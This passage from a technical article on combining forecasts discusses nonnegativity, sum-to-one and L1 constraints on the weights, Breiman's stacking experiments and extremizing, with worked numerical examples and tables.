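$$\Big(\sum_k w_k e_k\Big)^2 \le \sum_k w_k e_k^2,$$

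because the square of an average is never larger than the average of the squares. So in every period the combination's squared error is no larger than that of the worst forecast, however badly the forecaster estimates the weights. Suppose there are 20 forecasts with error variance 1, correlations of 0.95 and 40 past periods. Weights that only have to sum to one give an MSFE of about 1.86. Simplex weights cannot do worse than 1.00, provided that they are independent of the new errors. That is still no better than using one forecast, and the simple average would give 0.95.

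In Clemen and Winkler's extreme case, the combined forecast was −9.0%, but any nonnegative weights that sum to one would have given a forecast between 3.3% and 8.5%.

This protection needs both rules. Nonnegative weights of 0.9 and 0.9 would nearly double the forecast.

### The constraint as a change to the covariances

Choosing the portfolio with the smallest variance is the same mathematical problem, with shares instead of forecasts. The weights sum to one, and a negative weight is a short sale, in which the investor sells borrowed shares. *Risk Reduction in Large Portfolios* (Jagannathan and Ma, 2003) examines why banning short sales often reduced risk in practice. If one dominant factor moves all share prices, the best portfolio has extreme negative weights even without estimation error, so a ban should do harm.

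Their explanation is that the ban amounts to a correction of the estimated covariances. For forecasts, let $S$ be the estimated covariance matrix of the errors and $w$ the simplex weights that minimise the variance $w'Sw$. The vector $Sw$ lists the covariance of each forecast's error with the error of the combination. The optimality conditions are

$$Sw = v\mathbf{1} + \lambda, \qquad \lambda_k \ge 0, \qquad \lambda_k = 0 \text{ whenever } w_k > 0,$$

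where $v$ is the variance of the combined error. Every forecast with a positive weight has the same covariance $v$ with the combination. A forecast left out has a covariance of at least $v$, and $\lambda_k$ is the excess. The slope from regressing the error of an excluded forecast on the combined error is therefore at least 1, which generalises the condition for a negative weight with two forecasts.

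Now define an adjusted matrix

$$\tilde S = S - (\lambda\mathbf{1}' + \mathbf{1}\lambda').$$

Since $\mathbf{1}'w = 1$ and $\lambda'w = 0$, multiplying by $w$ gives

$$\tilde S w = v\mathbf{1} + \lambda - \lambda = v\mathbf{1}.$$

This is the condition for the minimum variance when the weights must sum to one but may be negative. So requiring nonnegative weights with the matrix $S$ gives the same weights as using the matrix $\tilde S$ with no sign restriction. Jagannathan, Ma and Zhang, in *A Note on “Risk reduction in large portfolios”*, prove that $\tilde S$ is a valid covariance matrix, meaning that no combination has a negative variance. They wrote the note because the original proof omitted a term that matters only when the weights also have an upper limit. The propositions hold with or without that limit.

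The adjustment reduces the error variance of an excluded forecast $k$ by $2\lambda_k$ and its covariance with another forecast $j$ by $\lambda_k + \lambda_j$. For the three forecasts with error variances 1, 3 and 5 and all correlations at 0.9, the best weights with no sign restriction are about 1.62, −0.20 and −0.42, and they give a combined error variance of 0.46. With nonnegative weights, the best choice is 1, 0 and 0, with a variance of 1. These weights are optimal because the first forecast's error has covariances of 1.56 and 2.01 with the other two errors, both larger than its own variance of 1. The excesses are $\lambda = (0, 0.56, 1.01)$, and the adjusted matrix is as follows.

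| | Estimated | Adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| Error variance of forecast 2 | 3 | 1.88 |
| Error variance of forecast 3 | 5 | 2.98 |
| Correlation of errors 1 and 2 | 0.90 | 0.73 |
| Correlation of errors 1 and 3 | 0.90 | 0.58 |
| Correlation of errors 2 and 3 | 0.90 | 0.81 |

In the adjusted matrix, the first error's covariance with each of the other two is exactly 1, the same as its own variance. Under this matrix, the other two forecasts are equivalent to the first forecast plus unrelated noise, so their best weight is zero.

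Whether that is an improvement depends on which matrix is closer to the true covariance matrix. If $S$ is right, the constraint more than doubles the error variance, from 0.46 to 1. If $\tilde S$ is right, the simplex weights are best, and the weights 1.62, −0.20 and −0.42 have an error variance of 1.54. The argument for the constraint is that an unusually large estimated covariance is more likely than the others to be too large by chance, so reducing it tends to move it towards its true value.

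Jagannathan and Ma found that once they banned short sales, the ordinary sample covariance matrix did as well as more elaborate estimates, including shrinkage estimates. They also show that, with normally distributed data, $\tilde S$ is the maximum likelihood estimate among all covariance matrices whose best weights satisfy the constraint. So restricting the covariances during estimation gives the same result as restricting the weights afterwards.

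Zou and colleagues apply this result to forecasts. The constraint changes only the entries of $S$ in the rows and columns of forecasts that it excludes, so it does not shrink high correlations in general. Three forecasts with equal error variances and correlations of 0.99 have equal best weights, so no constraint binds and $\tilde S = S$. Similarly, a shared shock adds the same amount to every entry of $S$ and leaves $w$ and $\lambda$ unchanged. For the constraint to bind, the forecasts must differ in accuracy or in how strongly their errors correlate with one another, though the difference can be real or an accident of the sample. Suppose three forecasts are equally accurate, and the first one's error has a correlation of 0.6 with each of the other two errors, which are uncorrelated with each other. The best weights are then −1/3, 2/3 and 2/3, so the constraint binds.

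### Breiman's experiments

In stacking, the combined models are often far more alike than economists' forecasts are, because the analyst builds them all from the same data. Breiman's *Stacked Regressions* (1996) is the main source for using nonnegative weights in stacking. He first tried limiting the sum of the squared weights, but settled on nonnegativity because it seemed to perform best.

In one experiment, Breiman used regression trees, which sort cases into groups with a series of yes-or-no questions and predict the average outcome of each group. He grew a large tree and pruned it back step by step to get 50 nested trees. The best single tree had 22 questions, while the stacked tree had 33 and predicted better. Chen, Klusowski and Tan write in *Error Reduction from Stacked Regressions* that this surprised Breiman. He thought the larger tree was "gathering strength" from the smaller ones,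 since stacking pulls the prediction for a small group towards the averages of the larger groups that contain it.

In another experiment, Breiman combined 40 linear regressions with different numbers of variables. On average, only about 3.1 of the 40 received any weight. Stacking also helped with ridge regressions, which penalise large coefficients, though not as clearly. He found that the stacked predictor nearly always beat the single model chosen by cross-validation, but cautioned that "a general proof is not yet in place".

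Breiman required only that the weights be nonnegative, having found that also making them sum to one made little difference. His weights summed to 0.96 for the trees and to between 0.7 and 0.9 for the linear regressions, according to Klusowski's slides for *Error Reduction from Stacked Regressions*. Later writers disagree about which constraints he used. Zou and colleagues list him among those who make the weights sum to one. Capezza, Palumbo and colleagues (2020), in *Additive stacking for disaggregate electricity demand forecasting*, write the problem with both constraints, but add that, according to Breiman, one can omit the sum-to-one constraint, whereas dropping positivity may hurt accuracy when the models are strongly correlated.

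He argued that nonnegative weights that sum to one work well because the combination is "interpolating", meaning that it always lies between the lowest and highest individual predictions and so cannot stray far. His own weights didn't sum to one, so this explanation doesn't quite apply to them. If nonnegative weights sum to 0.8, the combination lies between 0.8 times the lowest prediction and 0.8 times the highest, so it can fall outside the range of the predictions. The argument is nearly right for the trees but less accurate for the linear regressions.

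### A guarantee for nested regressions

Chen, Klusowski and Tan supplied a proof for a special case, nested least-squares regressions. Let $\hat f_k$ be the predictions of model $k$, with $\hat f_0 = 0$. Any combination of them can then be rewritten as

$$\sum_k w_k \hat f_k = \sum_k c_k\,(\hat f_k - \hat f_{k-1}), \qquad c_k = w_k + w_{k+1} + \dots + w_K.$$

The difference $\hat f_k - \hat f_{k-1}$ is what the $k$-th group of variables adds to the prediction, and $c_k$ is the share of it that the combination keeps. Choosing a single model keeps these contributions in full up to some group and drops the rest. Since $w_k = c_k - c_{k+1}$, nonnegative weights mean that the shares cannot rise from one group to the next.

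Their procedure penalises each model's weight in proportion to its number of variables. In the simplest version, the best share for a group, ignoring the constraint, is

$$c_k = 1 - \frac{\text{improvement in fit expected from pure noise variables}}{\text{actual improvement in fit}}.$$

Suppose three groups of four variables improve the fit by 40, 8 and 16 units, and four useless variables would improve it by 4 units on average.

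| Group | Improvement | Share kept, free | Share kept, nonnegative weights | Weight on model, free | Weight on model, nonnegative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 8 | 0.50 | 0.67 | −0.25 | 0 |
| 3 | 16 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

Without the constraint, the share kept rises from 0.50 for group 2 to 0.75 for group 3, so the second model has a negative weight. The constraint pools the two groups and keeps two thirds of both, because together they improve the fit by 24 and noise alone would improve it by 8. The shares are then equal, so the second model's weight is zero. Pooling like this is how 40 models can end up with only about three positive weights. The weights sum to 0.90, and in this setting the sum is always below one.

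The theorem establishes that the stacked model has a strictly smaller expected error than the single model that a criterion such as AIC or BIC selects. (These criteria score a model by its fit minus a penalty for its number of variables.) It holds for any true function and any sample size, under these conditions:

- The models are nested least-squares regressions, and each has at least three more coefficients than the one before. Some settings of the penalty require a larger gap.
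- The analyst chooses the sequence of models without using the outcomes that the regressions are fitted to.
- The inputs are fixed, and the noise is normal with a known variance.
- The weights come from the penalised fit, not from cross-validation as in Breiman's work.

The guaranteed gain is largest when the signal is weak or the sample is small. In simulations with 1,000 observations and 50 nested models, stacking did best when the signal was weak, where it beat even the best single model chosen with knowledge of the truth. Its advantage shrank as the signal grew stronger.

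The theorem compares stacking with selecting one model, not nonnegative weights with free ones, so it supports combining more than it supports the constraint. In the example, the free shares of 0.90, 0.50 and 0.75 shrink the predictions too. Chen, Klusowski and Tan mention that Peng (2023) also studied nested models and dropped the requirement that the shares never rise, but kept each share within fixed limits. That estimator also has guarantees, though against a different benchmark.

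### A case where the constraint made no difference

Breiman's finding did not hold for classification, which assigns each case to a category. Ting and Witten combined a decision tree, a naive Bayes classifier (which treats the attributes as independent within each category) and a nearest-neighbour method (which looks up the most similar past cases). Each method gave a probability for each category. For each category, a regression combined the three probabilities into a score, and the case went to the category with the highest score.

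One study ran the regressions in three ways on ten datasets: with a constant and free weights, with free weights and no constant, and with nonnegative weights and no constant. In nine datasets, the error rates of the three versions differed by at most 0.1 percentage points. In the tenth, which had only 368 cases, the error rate was 15.2% with nonnegative weights and 15.8% with the other two versions, a difference of about two cases.

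This result conflicts less with Breiman's than it may seem to. Ting and Witten estimated three weights per category from at least 200 cases, so the loss from estimating free weights should be around 1.5% at most, whereas Breiman had 40 or 50 nearly identical models. Classification is also less sensitive to the weights, because a change in them matters only if it changes which category has the highest score.

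Ting and Witten still recommended the constraint because it makes the weights easier to interpret. For one category in an artificial dataset, the free weights were −0.29, 0.21 and 0.81, and the nonnegative ones were 0, 0.13 and 0.65. The nonnegative weights show more clearly that the nearest-neighbour method dominates. But it is risky to read the weights as a ranking of the methods, since a method that does well on its own can get a weight of zero.

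### What the constraint cannot do

If two forecasts are identical, nonnegativity does not determine how to divide the weight between them. Zou and colleagues give the same sufficient condition for unique weights with and without the constraint: no forecast is an exact linear combination of the others. If the two weights must sum to one, the pairs (0.2, 0.8) and (0.9, 0.1) fit equally well, and the constraint only rules out pairs such as (5, −4). Every permitted pair gives the same combined forecast, so the choice of pair does no harm unless the forecasts later diverge.

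If the forecasts are almost identical, the weights are unique but still unstable. With two equally good forecasts, a correlation of 0.99 and 40 past periods, the unconstrained estimate of a forecast's weight falls outside the range from 0 to 1 about 65% of the time. The constrained regression then gives all the weight to one forecast, and either forecast is equally likely to get it. The variance of the constrained weight is 0.19, higher than the 0.128 at a correlation of 0.95. The constraint therefore limits the damage from collinearity but doesn't make the weights reliable. A forecaster who re-estimates them each quarter may see the whole weight move from one forecast to the other.

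Nonnegative weights also cannot use the gap between two forecasts to correct an error that both make, as the weights −1 and 2 did when they combined forecasts of 6 and 8 into the correct 10. Still, Radchenko and colleagues find that trimming helps by lowering the variance of the estimated weights. They also find that the threshold of zero is arbitrary, so a slightly negative threshold may do better.

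The sum-to-one constraint causes part of this limitation. With nonnegativity alone, a weight of 1.25 on the second forecast also gives 10, so the regression can correct forecasts that are too low by a constant percentage. Adding a constant term corrects forecasts that are too low by a constant amount.

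## What requiring the weights to sum to one does

The sum-to-one constraint governs the overall level of the combined forecast. For any weights, the error of the combination splits into two parts:

$$y - \sum_k w_k f_k = \Big(1 - \sum_k w_k\Big)\,y + \sum_k w_k e_k,$$

where $e_k = y - f_k$ is the error of forecast $k$. If the weights sum to one, the first part vanishes. Otherwise a fraction of the outcome itself ends up in the error.

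### Bias and serial correlation

If every forecast is unbiased, the second part averages zero and the bias of the combination is $(1 - \sum_k w_k)$ times the mean of the series, which is zero for any mean when the weights sum to one. For a series with a mean of 100, weights that sum to 0.9 give forecasts that are 10 too low on average. For a growth rate with a mean of 2%, the same weights give forecasts that are only 0.2 percentage points too low on average.

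Francis Diebold pointed out a second consequence in 1988, in an argument that Zou and colleagues reproduce. Many economic series are serially correlated, meaning that a high value tends to follow a high value. If the weights don't sum to one, the combined forecast's error contains part of $y$, so its errors will generally be serially correlated too, even when those of the individual forecasts are not.

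If a series has mean zero and each value is 0.9 times the previous one plus an unpredictable shock, the best forecast is 0.9 times the last value, and its errors are just the shocks. If every forecaster predicts this value but the weights sum to 0.9, successive errors of the combined forecast have a correlation of 0.12. If the weights sum to 0.8, the correlation is 0.28. Whoever combined the forecasts could then have predicted part of each error from the one before.

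The constraint removes only this source of serial correlation. If the individual errors are serially correlated, their weighted sum usually is too. The sum can be serially correlated even when the individual errors are not, because one forecaster's error may be correlated with another's error in the previous period.

### Granger and Ramanathan's three regressions

Granger and Ramanathan compared weights that sum to one, free weights, and free weights with a constant. Zou and colleagues give the formula that links the first two. Let $F$ be the table of past forecasts, with one row per period, and let $\hat w$ be the free weights. The sum-to-one weights are

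$$\hat w - \kappa\,(F'F)^{-1}\mathbf{1}, \qquad \kappa = \frac{\mathbf{1}'\hat w - 1}{\mathbf{1}'(F'F)^{-1}\mathbf{1}}.$$

This moves the free weights to the point on the sum-to-one line where the fit worsens least. In the sales example, the free weights are 0.516 and 0.504, $\kappa$ is 28 and $(F'F)^{-1}\mathbf{1}$ is $(-0.0063, 0.0070)$. Subtracting $\kappa (F'F)^{-1}\mathbf{1}$ from the free weights gives 0.692 and 0.308. Correcting a sum that was only 0.02 too high moves each weight by almost 0.2, in opposite directions, because the forecasts are collinear and shifting weight from one to the other hardly changes the fit.

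Requiring the weights to sum to one raises the sum of squared errors by $\kappa^2\,\mathbf{1}'(F'F)^{-1}\mathbf{1}$, here from 8.22 to 8.77. On the data used to estimate the weights, free weights with a constant always fit at least as well as free weights alone, which fit at least as well as weights that sum to one.

The next table shows that this ordering means little. For the last column, we hold out each month in turn, estimate the weights from the other four months, and predict the held-out month.

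| | Constant | Weight on A | Weight on B | MSFE, same five months | MSFE, held-out months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple average | none | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.85 | 1.85 |
| Weights sum to one | none | 0.69 | 0.31 | 1.75 | 2.92 |
| Free weights | none | 0.52 | 0.50 | 1.64 | 5.14 |
| Free weights with a constant | 9.2 | 0.80 | −0.21 | 1.19 | 9.67 |

The ranking reverses completely. Five months is a very short record for estimating three coefficients, but the mechanism is general. With $T$ periods and an error variance of $\sigma_c^2$ for the best combination, estimating an unnecessary coefficient lowers the average squared error on past data by about $\sigma_c^2/T$, because the coefficient fits some of the noise, and raises the MSFE on new data by about the same amount.

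### When a restriction pays

Clemen's case for restrictions, against Granger and Ramanathan's free weights with a constant, was that they may make the forecasts more efficient. It is possible to say when, using the formula above. Let $s$ be the sum of the best free weights. Imposing a sum of one saves one coefficient, which is worth about $\sigma_c^2/T$. If $s$ is not one, it also costs

$$\frac{(s-1)^2}{T\,\mathbf{1}'(F'F)^{-1}\mathbf{1}}.$$

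The variance of the estimated sum of the weights is $\sigma_c^2\,\mathbf{1}'(F'F)^{-1}\mathbf{1}$. Requiring the weights to sum to one therefore reduces variance by more than it adds in squared bias whenever the true sum $s$ lies within one standard error of one, so the constraint can improve the forecasts even when it is false.

Trenkler and Liski (1986) extended Clemen's results by using an F-test to decide whether to impose linear restrictions. For this single restriction, the test statistic is the square of the distance between the estimated sum and one, measured in standard errors. *Nonnegativity Restricted Least Squares combinations* (1992) shows analytically that the gain from equality or inequality constraints depends on the number of past observations and the mean level of the series. For the sum constraint, at least, this is because the standard error of the estimated sum depends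 on both. With 40 periods, an error variance of 1, and two forecasts that each have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.95, that standard error is about 0.07 if the series has a mean of 2 and about 0.002 if the mean is 100.

If a series stays far from zero and the forecasts are unbiased, a regression without a constant will give weights that sum to very close to one, even if the sum is unconstrained. Weights that sum to 0.9 would come from some other procedure, such as shrinking every weight towards zero.

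The early empirical evidence mildly favors the constraint. Clemen combined forecasts of US gross national product, re-estimating the weights over time, and found small gains from restricting them. *An empirical investigation of combinations of economic forecasts* found that a restricted combination of econometric forecasts beat an unrestricted one and the simple average, but not the best individual forecast. Radchenko and colleagues describe the later results for the unrestricted regression as mixed.

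### Why collinearity remains

With $K$ forecasts, the sum-to-one constraint leaves $K-1$ weights to estimate. It doesn't limit the size of any weight, so two forecasts could have weights of 500 and −499.

The constraint also fixes the sum of the weights, which the data already determine quite well, but leaves the uncertainty about how to split that sum between similar forecasts.

With 20 forecasts and 40 periods, the constraint reduces estimation error only modestly. If the data are normally distributed with a mean of zero and the best weights sum to one, estimating the weights multiplies the MSFE of the best combination by 1.95 with the constraint, 2.05 without it, and 2.16 with free weights and a constant. All three results are poor, and the simple average or a single forecast would usually do better.

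Aksu and Gunter (1992) tested nonnegativity and the sum-to-one rule separately on three macroeconomic series and 37 series from individual firms. Combinations with nonnegative weights were at least as accurate as the simple average and more accurate than the other regression methods, including the one that only required the weights to sum to one. We should expect this if the main problem is how to divide the weight among similar forecasts.

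### Biased forecasts

The unbiasedness argument assumes that the individual forecasts are unbiased. If they are not, and the weights sum to one, the combination's bias is the weighted average of their biases. In the sales example, forecast B is 1 too low on average and has a weight of 0.31, so the combination is 0.31 too low on average.

Adding a constant to the regression removes this bias from the past data, as Weiss and colleagues note, and the weights can still be required to sum to one. In the sales example, regressing $y - f_2$ on $f_1 - f_2$ with a constant gives a constant of 0.5 and equal weights. This is the simple average corrected for its bias of 0.5, and its MSFE on the same five months is 1.6.

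The constant is one more coefficient to estimate, so including it improves the combined forecast only if the squared bias of the combination is larger than about $\sigma_c^2/T$. With an error variance of 1 and 40 periods, the bias must exceed about 0.16. The bias must also persist, because a constant estimated when forecasts were too low will make the combined forecast worse once the forecasters have corrected themselves.

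A constant also makes it possible to have unbiased combinations whose weights do not sum to one. If the individual forecasts are unbiased and the series has mean $\mu$, the constant must be $(1 - \sum_k w_k)\mu$, and the combination becomes

$$\mu + \sum_k w_k (f_k - \mu).$$

The sum of the weights now controls how far the combination moves from the mean. A sum below one pulls the combination towards the mean, a sum above one pushes it away, and either can be right. Clemen's 1989 review describes a Bayesian version by Bordley, in which the constant reflects what the decision maker believed before seeing the forecasts.

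### When the best sum is below one

A forecast varies too much if it contains noise unrelated to the outcome. If its deviations from the mean consist of a useful part with variance 3 and noise with variance 1, the best multiplier for the deviations is 3/4. Using a multiplier of one instead adds 0.25 to the MSFE.

Combining forecasts reduces the loss from requiring the weights to sum to one. If four forecasts share the same useful part and have independent noise, the noise in their average has a variance of 0.25. The best sum of the weights rises to 0.92, and requiring a sum of one adds 0.02 to the MSFE.

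But averaging cannot remove noise that the forecasts share. If a series' deviations from its mean halve each period, apart from new shocks, a forecast of no change is twice as far from the mean as it should be. Its deviation must be multiplied by 0.5, so the weights on ten such forecasts must sum to 0.5. Overfitted models share errors in a similar way, which may be why Breiman's weights for linear regressions summed to between 0.7 and 0.9. Le and Clarke generalise the constraint by requiring the weights to sum to a number $m$, which need not be one.

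### When the best sum is above one

The opposite case arises when each forecaster holds only part of the information. Suppose that

$$y = 100 + a + b + u,$$

where $a$, $b$ and $u$ are independent with mean zero and variance 1. Forecaster 1 observes $a$ and predicts $100 + a$. Forecaster 2 observes $b$ and predicts $100 + b$. If the forecasts are 104 and 106, the best combination is $100 + 4 + 6 = 110$, which uses weights of 1 and 1 and a constant of −100. Any average of the two lies between 104 and 106. The simple average has an MSFE of 1.5, the best that weights summing to one can achieve without a constant, and the combination that adds the two pieces of information has an MSFE of 1.

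Satopää and Ungar (2015), in *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts*, call a forecast reliable if the outcome averages $x$ whenever the forecast is $x$. They prove that a weighted average of different reliable forecasts, with nonnegative weights that sum to one, is never reliable itself, because it stays too close to the mean. Ranjan and Gneiting had proved this for probability forecasts in 2010.

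The linear part of the argument is short. If $f_k$ is reliable, its covariance with the outcome equals its own variance. The slope from regressing the outcome on the average is therefore

$$\frac{\sum_k w_k \mathrm{var}(f_k)}{\mathrm{var}\big(\sum_k w_k f_k\big)}.$$

The variance of an average of different forecasts with the same mean is smaller than the average of their variances, so the slope is above one. Multiplying the average's deviation from the mean by this slope improves the combined forecast.

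For probabilities, people call this adjustment extremizing, because it usually moves the average towards 0 or 1. Satopää and Ungar give the example of several forecasters who independently put the probability of an event at 0.9. If they rely on different evidence, the combined probability should be higher, but the mean and the median are both 0.9. With two forecasters, a base rate of 50% and evidence that is independent given the outcome, Bayes' rule multiplies their odds of 9 to 1 to give 81 to 1, a probability of 0.988.

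The direction in which to move an average forecast depends on the base rate. In another of Satopää and Ungar's examples, it rains on 20% of days and the average forecast for tomorrow is 30%. Moving the forecast towards the nearer extreme would lower it, but it should rise because the evidence points to a higher chance of rain than usual. If two forecasters both say 30% based on independent evidence, Bayes' rule gives 42%. Satopää and Ungar therefore define extremizing as a move away from the mean of the outcome, which also makes sense for quantities such as economic growth. Their procedure estimates the weights and the size of the move together, and it improved on the weighted average in each of their examples with simulated and real data.

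*Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) describes a common way to extremize probabilities, which is to convert the $K$ forecasts to log-odds and add them up with weights of $a/K$. The weights sum to $a$, and a value above one extremizes. The paper finds that the Bayesian combination usually extremizes the average forecast, though less so as the forecasters share more information, and that sometimes the right adjustment is towards the base rate.

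The same pattern holds for point forecasts. If $K$ reliable forecasts have equal variances and a correlation of $\rho$ with one another, and each has the same information about the outcome, the best weights sum to

$$\frac{K}{1 + (K-1)\rho}.$$

| Correlation between forecasts | Best sum, 2 forecasts | Best sum, 10 forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 10.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.82 |
| 0.95 | 1.03 | 1.05 |

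*Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) gives an example of the bottom row. Extremizing generally improves average probability forecasts, but teams of "superforecasters", people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments, often need little or none. They know a lot and share it, so each member's forecast already reflects most of what their teammates know.

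When forecasts are similar, there is therefore little reason on these grounds to let the weights sum to anything other than one. With two forecasts of variance 1, a correlation of 0.95, an error variance of 1 and 40 periods, the estimated sum in a regression with a constant has a standard error of 0.16. The best sum, 1.03, differs from one by much less than that, so requiring the weights to sum to one gives a lower MSFE than estimating the sum.

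Noise can also offset the effect of missing information on the best weights. If forecasters 1 and 2 each add independent noise with variance 1 to what they observe, the best weights in the example fall from 1 and 1 to 0.5 and 0.5. The simple average then has the best weights, even though neither forecast is reliable and each forecaster lacks half of the information.

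## Allowing limited negative weights

Forecasters can let weights go below zero by a limited amount. Radchenko and colleagues propose moving the threshold from zero to −c, where the forecaster chooses c. With c = 0 the weights are nonnegative, and with a very large c they are free.

The next table extends the earlier calculation for two forecasts whose errors have a correlation of 0.95, with 40 past periods and σ₂ = 1. Any estimated weight below the floor moves up to it, and the other weight moves down so that the two still sum to one. The last four columns give the MSFE.

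| $\sigma_1$ | Best weight on forecast 1 | Floor at 0 | Floor at −0.2 | Floor at −0.4 | No floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.988 | 0.993 | 0.997 | 0.999 |
| 1.05 | 0.02 | 1.012 | 1.014 | 1.018 | 1.025 |
| 1.10 | −0.38 | 1.007 | 0.998 | 0.995 | 1.008 |
| 1.20 | −0.88 | 1.000 | 0.952 | 0.917 | 0.899 |

Lowering the floor from 0 to −0.2 raises the MSFE by at most 0.5% in the two rows where the best weight is positive. It reduces the MSFE by about 1% in the third row and 5% in the fourth. A small relaxation therefore increases the MSFE only slightly if it is unnecessary.

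In the third row the best of these floors is −0.4, close to the best weight of −0.38. Radchenko and colleagues prove that the best floor equals the best weight if the estimated weight is right on average. A floor there raises every estimate that is too low to the best weight and leaves the others unchanged. A higher floor would push some estimates past the best weight, and a lower one would leave some estimates too low.

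The result is a little awkward, because a forecaster who knew the best threshold would also know the best weight and could use it directly. The method is useful only if a rough threshold is good enough. Radchenko and colleagues argue that a threshold is easier to find than the best weight, since finding it does not require estimating and inverting a covariance matrix. That is true of the search, but the forecaster still needs the matrix to get the weights.

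### Five ways to limit the weights

With two forecasts, there is only one sensible way to apply the floor. With three or more, the forecaster has to decide how the other weights should adjust. Radchenko and colleagues compare five methods. Three of them start from the free weights and change them afterwards:

1. Raise every weight below −c to −c, then multiply all the weights by a common factor so that they sum to one. The factor also shrinks the negative weights, so they end up slightly above −c.
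2. Raise every weight below −c to −c, and rescale only the others.
3. Shrink the weights below −c in proportion, so that the lowest becomes exactly −c, and rescale the others. Unlike method 2, this preserves the differences between the very negative weights.

The other two build the limit into the estimation. They minimise the estimated error variance $w'\hat\Sigma w$ over weights that sum to one, subject to one further condition:

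4. No weight may be below −c.
5. The absolute values of the weights may add up to at most $1 + \tilde c$:

$$\sum_k |w_k| \le 1 + \tilde c.$$

The condition in method 5 is an L1 limit, which portfolio theory uses to cap an investor's total positions, including short sales. Fan, Zhang and Yu (2008) show in *Asset Allocation and Risk Assessment with Gross Exposure Constraints for Vast Portfolios* that if the positive weights add up to $p$ and the negative ones to $-n$, then $p - n = 1$ and $p + n \le 1 + \tilde c$, so $n$ can be at most $\tilde c/2$. They describe a limit of 1.6 as typical, which means the positive weights can total 1.3 and the negative weights −0.3. A limit of 1 rules out negative weights.

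The three forecasts with error variances of 1, 3 and 5 and correlations of 0.9 show how the methods differ when c is 0.1 and the L1 limit is 1.2. This L1 limit allows a total negative weight of 0.1.

| Method | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Sum of absolute weights | Error variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free weights | 1.62 | −0.20 | −0.42 | 2.24 | 0.46 |
| 1. Trim, rescale all | 1.14 | −0.07 | −0.07 | 1.28 | 0.80 |
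| 2. Trim, rescale the others | 1.20 | −0.10 | −0.10 | 1.40 | 0.73 |
| 3. Shrink in proportion | 1.15 | −0.05 | −0.10 | 1.29 | 0.78 |
| 4. Floor during estimation | 1.20 | −0.10 | −0.10 | 1.40 | 0.73 |
| 5. L1 limit of 1.2 | 1.10 | 0 | −0.10 | 1.20 | 0.82 |
| Nonnegative weights | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Even this small amount of negative weight removes a third to a half of the variance that the nonnegativity constraint adds. But these variances are calculated as if the covariance matrix were exactly right, so methods that permit more negative weight will tend to look better.

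A fairer comparison gives methods 4 and 5 the same total negative weight. With an L1 limit of 1.4, the weights are 1.2, 0 and −0.2, and the variance is 0.67, compared with 0.73 under the floor. The L1 limit lets the optimiser choose where to put the negative weight, and all of it goes to the third forecast, which is the least accurate. The second forecast gets a negative weight only when the total negative weight exceeds about 0.43.

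There is a small mistake in the published example. Radchenko and colleagues report the weights (1.1, 0, −0.1) for method 5 with $\tilde c = 1.3226$. Their formula then gives a limit of 2.3226 on the sum of the absolute weights. The absolute values of the free weights add up to only 2.24, so the limit would have no effect and the method would return the free weights. Setting $\tilde c = 0.2$ gives the reported weights.

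### Why the L1 limit controls estimation error

Fan and colleagues explain why the L1 limit works when there are many weights to estimate. Suppose that we judge a combination by its estimated variance $w'\hat\Sigma w$, when the true variance is $w'\Sigma w$. The difference is a sum over all pairs of forecasts, in which each pair contributes the product of its two weights and the error in its covariance. Replacing every error by the largest one gives

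$$|w'\hat\Sigma w - w'\Sigma w| \;\le\; \max_{j,k}|\hat\Sigma_{jk} - \Sigma_{jk}| \,\Big(\sum_k |w_k|\Big)^2.$$

The number of forecasts affects the bound only through the largest error, which grows only slowly as forecasts are added. If the L1 limit is 1, the error in the variance is at most the largest error in any single covariance. A limit of 1.6 multiplies that bound by 2.56, and a limit of 2 multiplies it by 4.

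A floor on each weight does not give the same protection, because the total negative weight it allows grows with the number of forecasts. With $K$ forecasts and a floor of $-c$, the negative weights can add up to $-(K-1)c$. For c = 0.1, that is −0.2 with three forecasts but −4.9 with 50. With 50 forecasts, the absolute weights could then add up to 10.8, and the bound would be 117 times the largest error.

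The L1 limit also restricts how far the combined forecast can lie outside the range of the individual forecasts. If the negative weights add up to at most $n$ in absolute value, that distance is at most $n$ times the width of the range. In Clemen and Winkler's extreme case, an L1 limit of 1.2 would have kept the combined growth forecast between 2.8% and 9.0%, whereas the free weights gave −9.0%.

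Fan and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with 252 simulated daily returns on 500 shares. When the covariances are known, the best portfolio's risk stops falling once the limit reaches about 3. When the covariances are estimated, the portfolio's actual risk starts to diverge from its estimated risk at a limit of about 2. Beyond that, the estimated risk falls to zero while the actual risk rises.

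### Choosing the limit from past data

The forecaster still needs a value for c or $\tilde c$. Radchenko and colleagues choose it in the way that stacking scores its models, by testing each candidate on periods that played no part in estimating the weights:

1. Split the past record at some date. Estimate the covariance matrix and the weights from the earlier part.
2. For each candidate value of c, apply the limit and calculate the MSFE of the combination in the later part.
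3. Repeat this for several split dates, and average the MSFEs for each candidate.
4. Choose the candidate with the lowest average, and use it to limit the weights for the next forecast.

They place the splits at 80, 85, 90 and 95% of the record and try thresholds from 0 down to −5 in steps of 0.1. If several thresholds tie, they take the one closest to zero. They repeat the procedure for each forecast, so the threshold can change over time.

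This is a fragile way to choose the threshold when the record is short. In their application to survey data, the first record has 58 quarters, and the four splits leave about 12, 9, 6 and 3 quarters for testing. The last three quarters are in all four test sets and have about half of the weight in the average. An unusual event in those quarters will strongly influence the threshold.

### A simulation with a negative best weight

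Radchenko and colleagues first test the idea on a simulated series in which each value is φ times the previous one plus a random shock with variance 1. One forecast repeats the last value. The other is φ² times the value before that, which is the best forecast when the last value is not yet known. They estimate the weight from 30 observations and repeat the experiment a million times.

With φ = −0.5, the next value will probably be on the opposite side of the mean from the last one, so repeating the last value is a poor forecast. Its error variance is 4, compared with 1.25 for the other forecast. The best weight on the repeated value is −0.29, which moves the combined forecast away from the last value.

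The best threshold in the simulation is −0.26 rather than −0.29, probably because the weight and the forecasts come from the same short series, a case the proof does not cover. Trimming at −0.26 reduces the variance of the estimated weight from 0.0125 to 0.0049. Trimming at zero reduces it to 0.0001, but the estimate then has a bias of 0.287 because nearly every estimate becomes zero.

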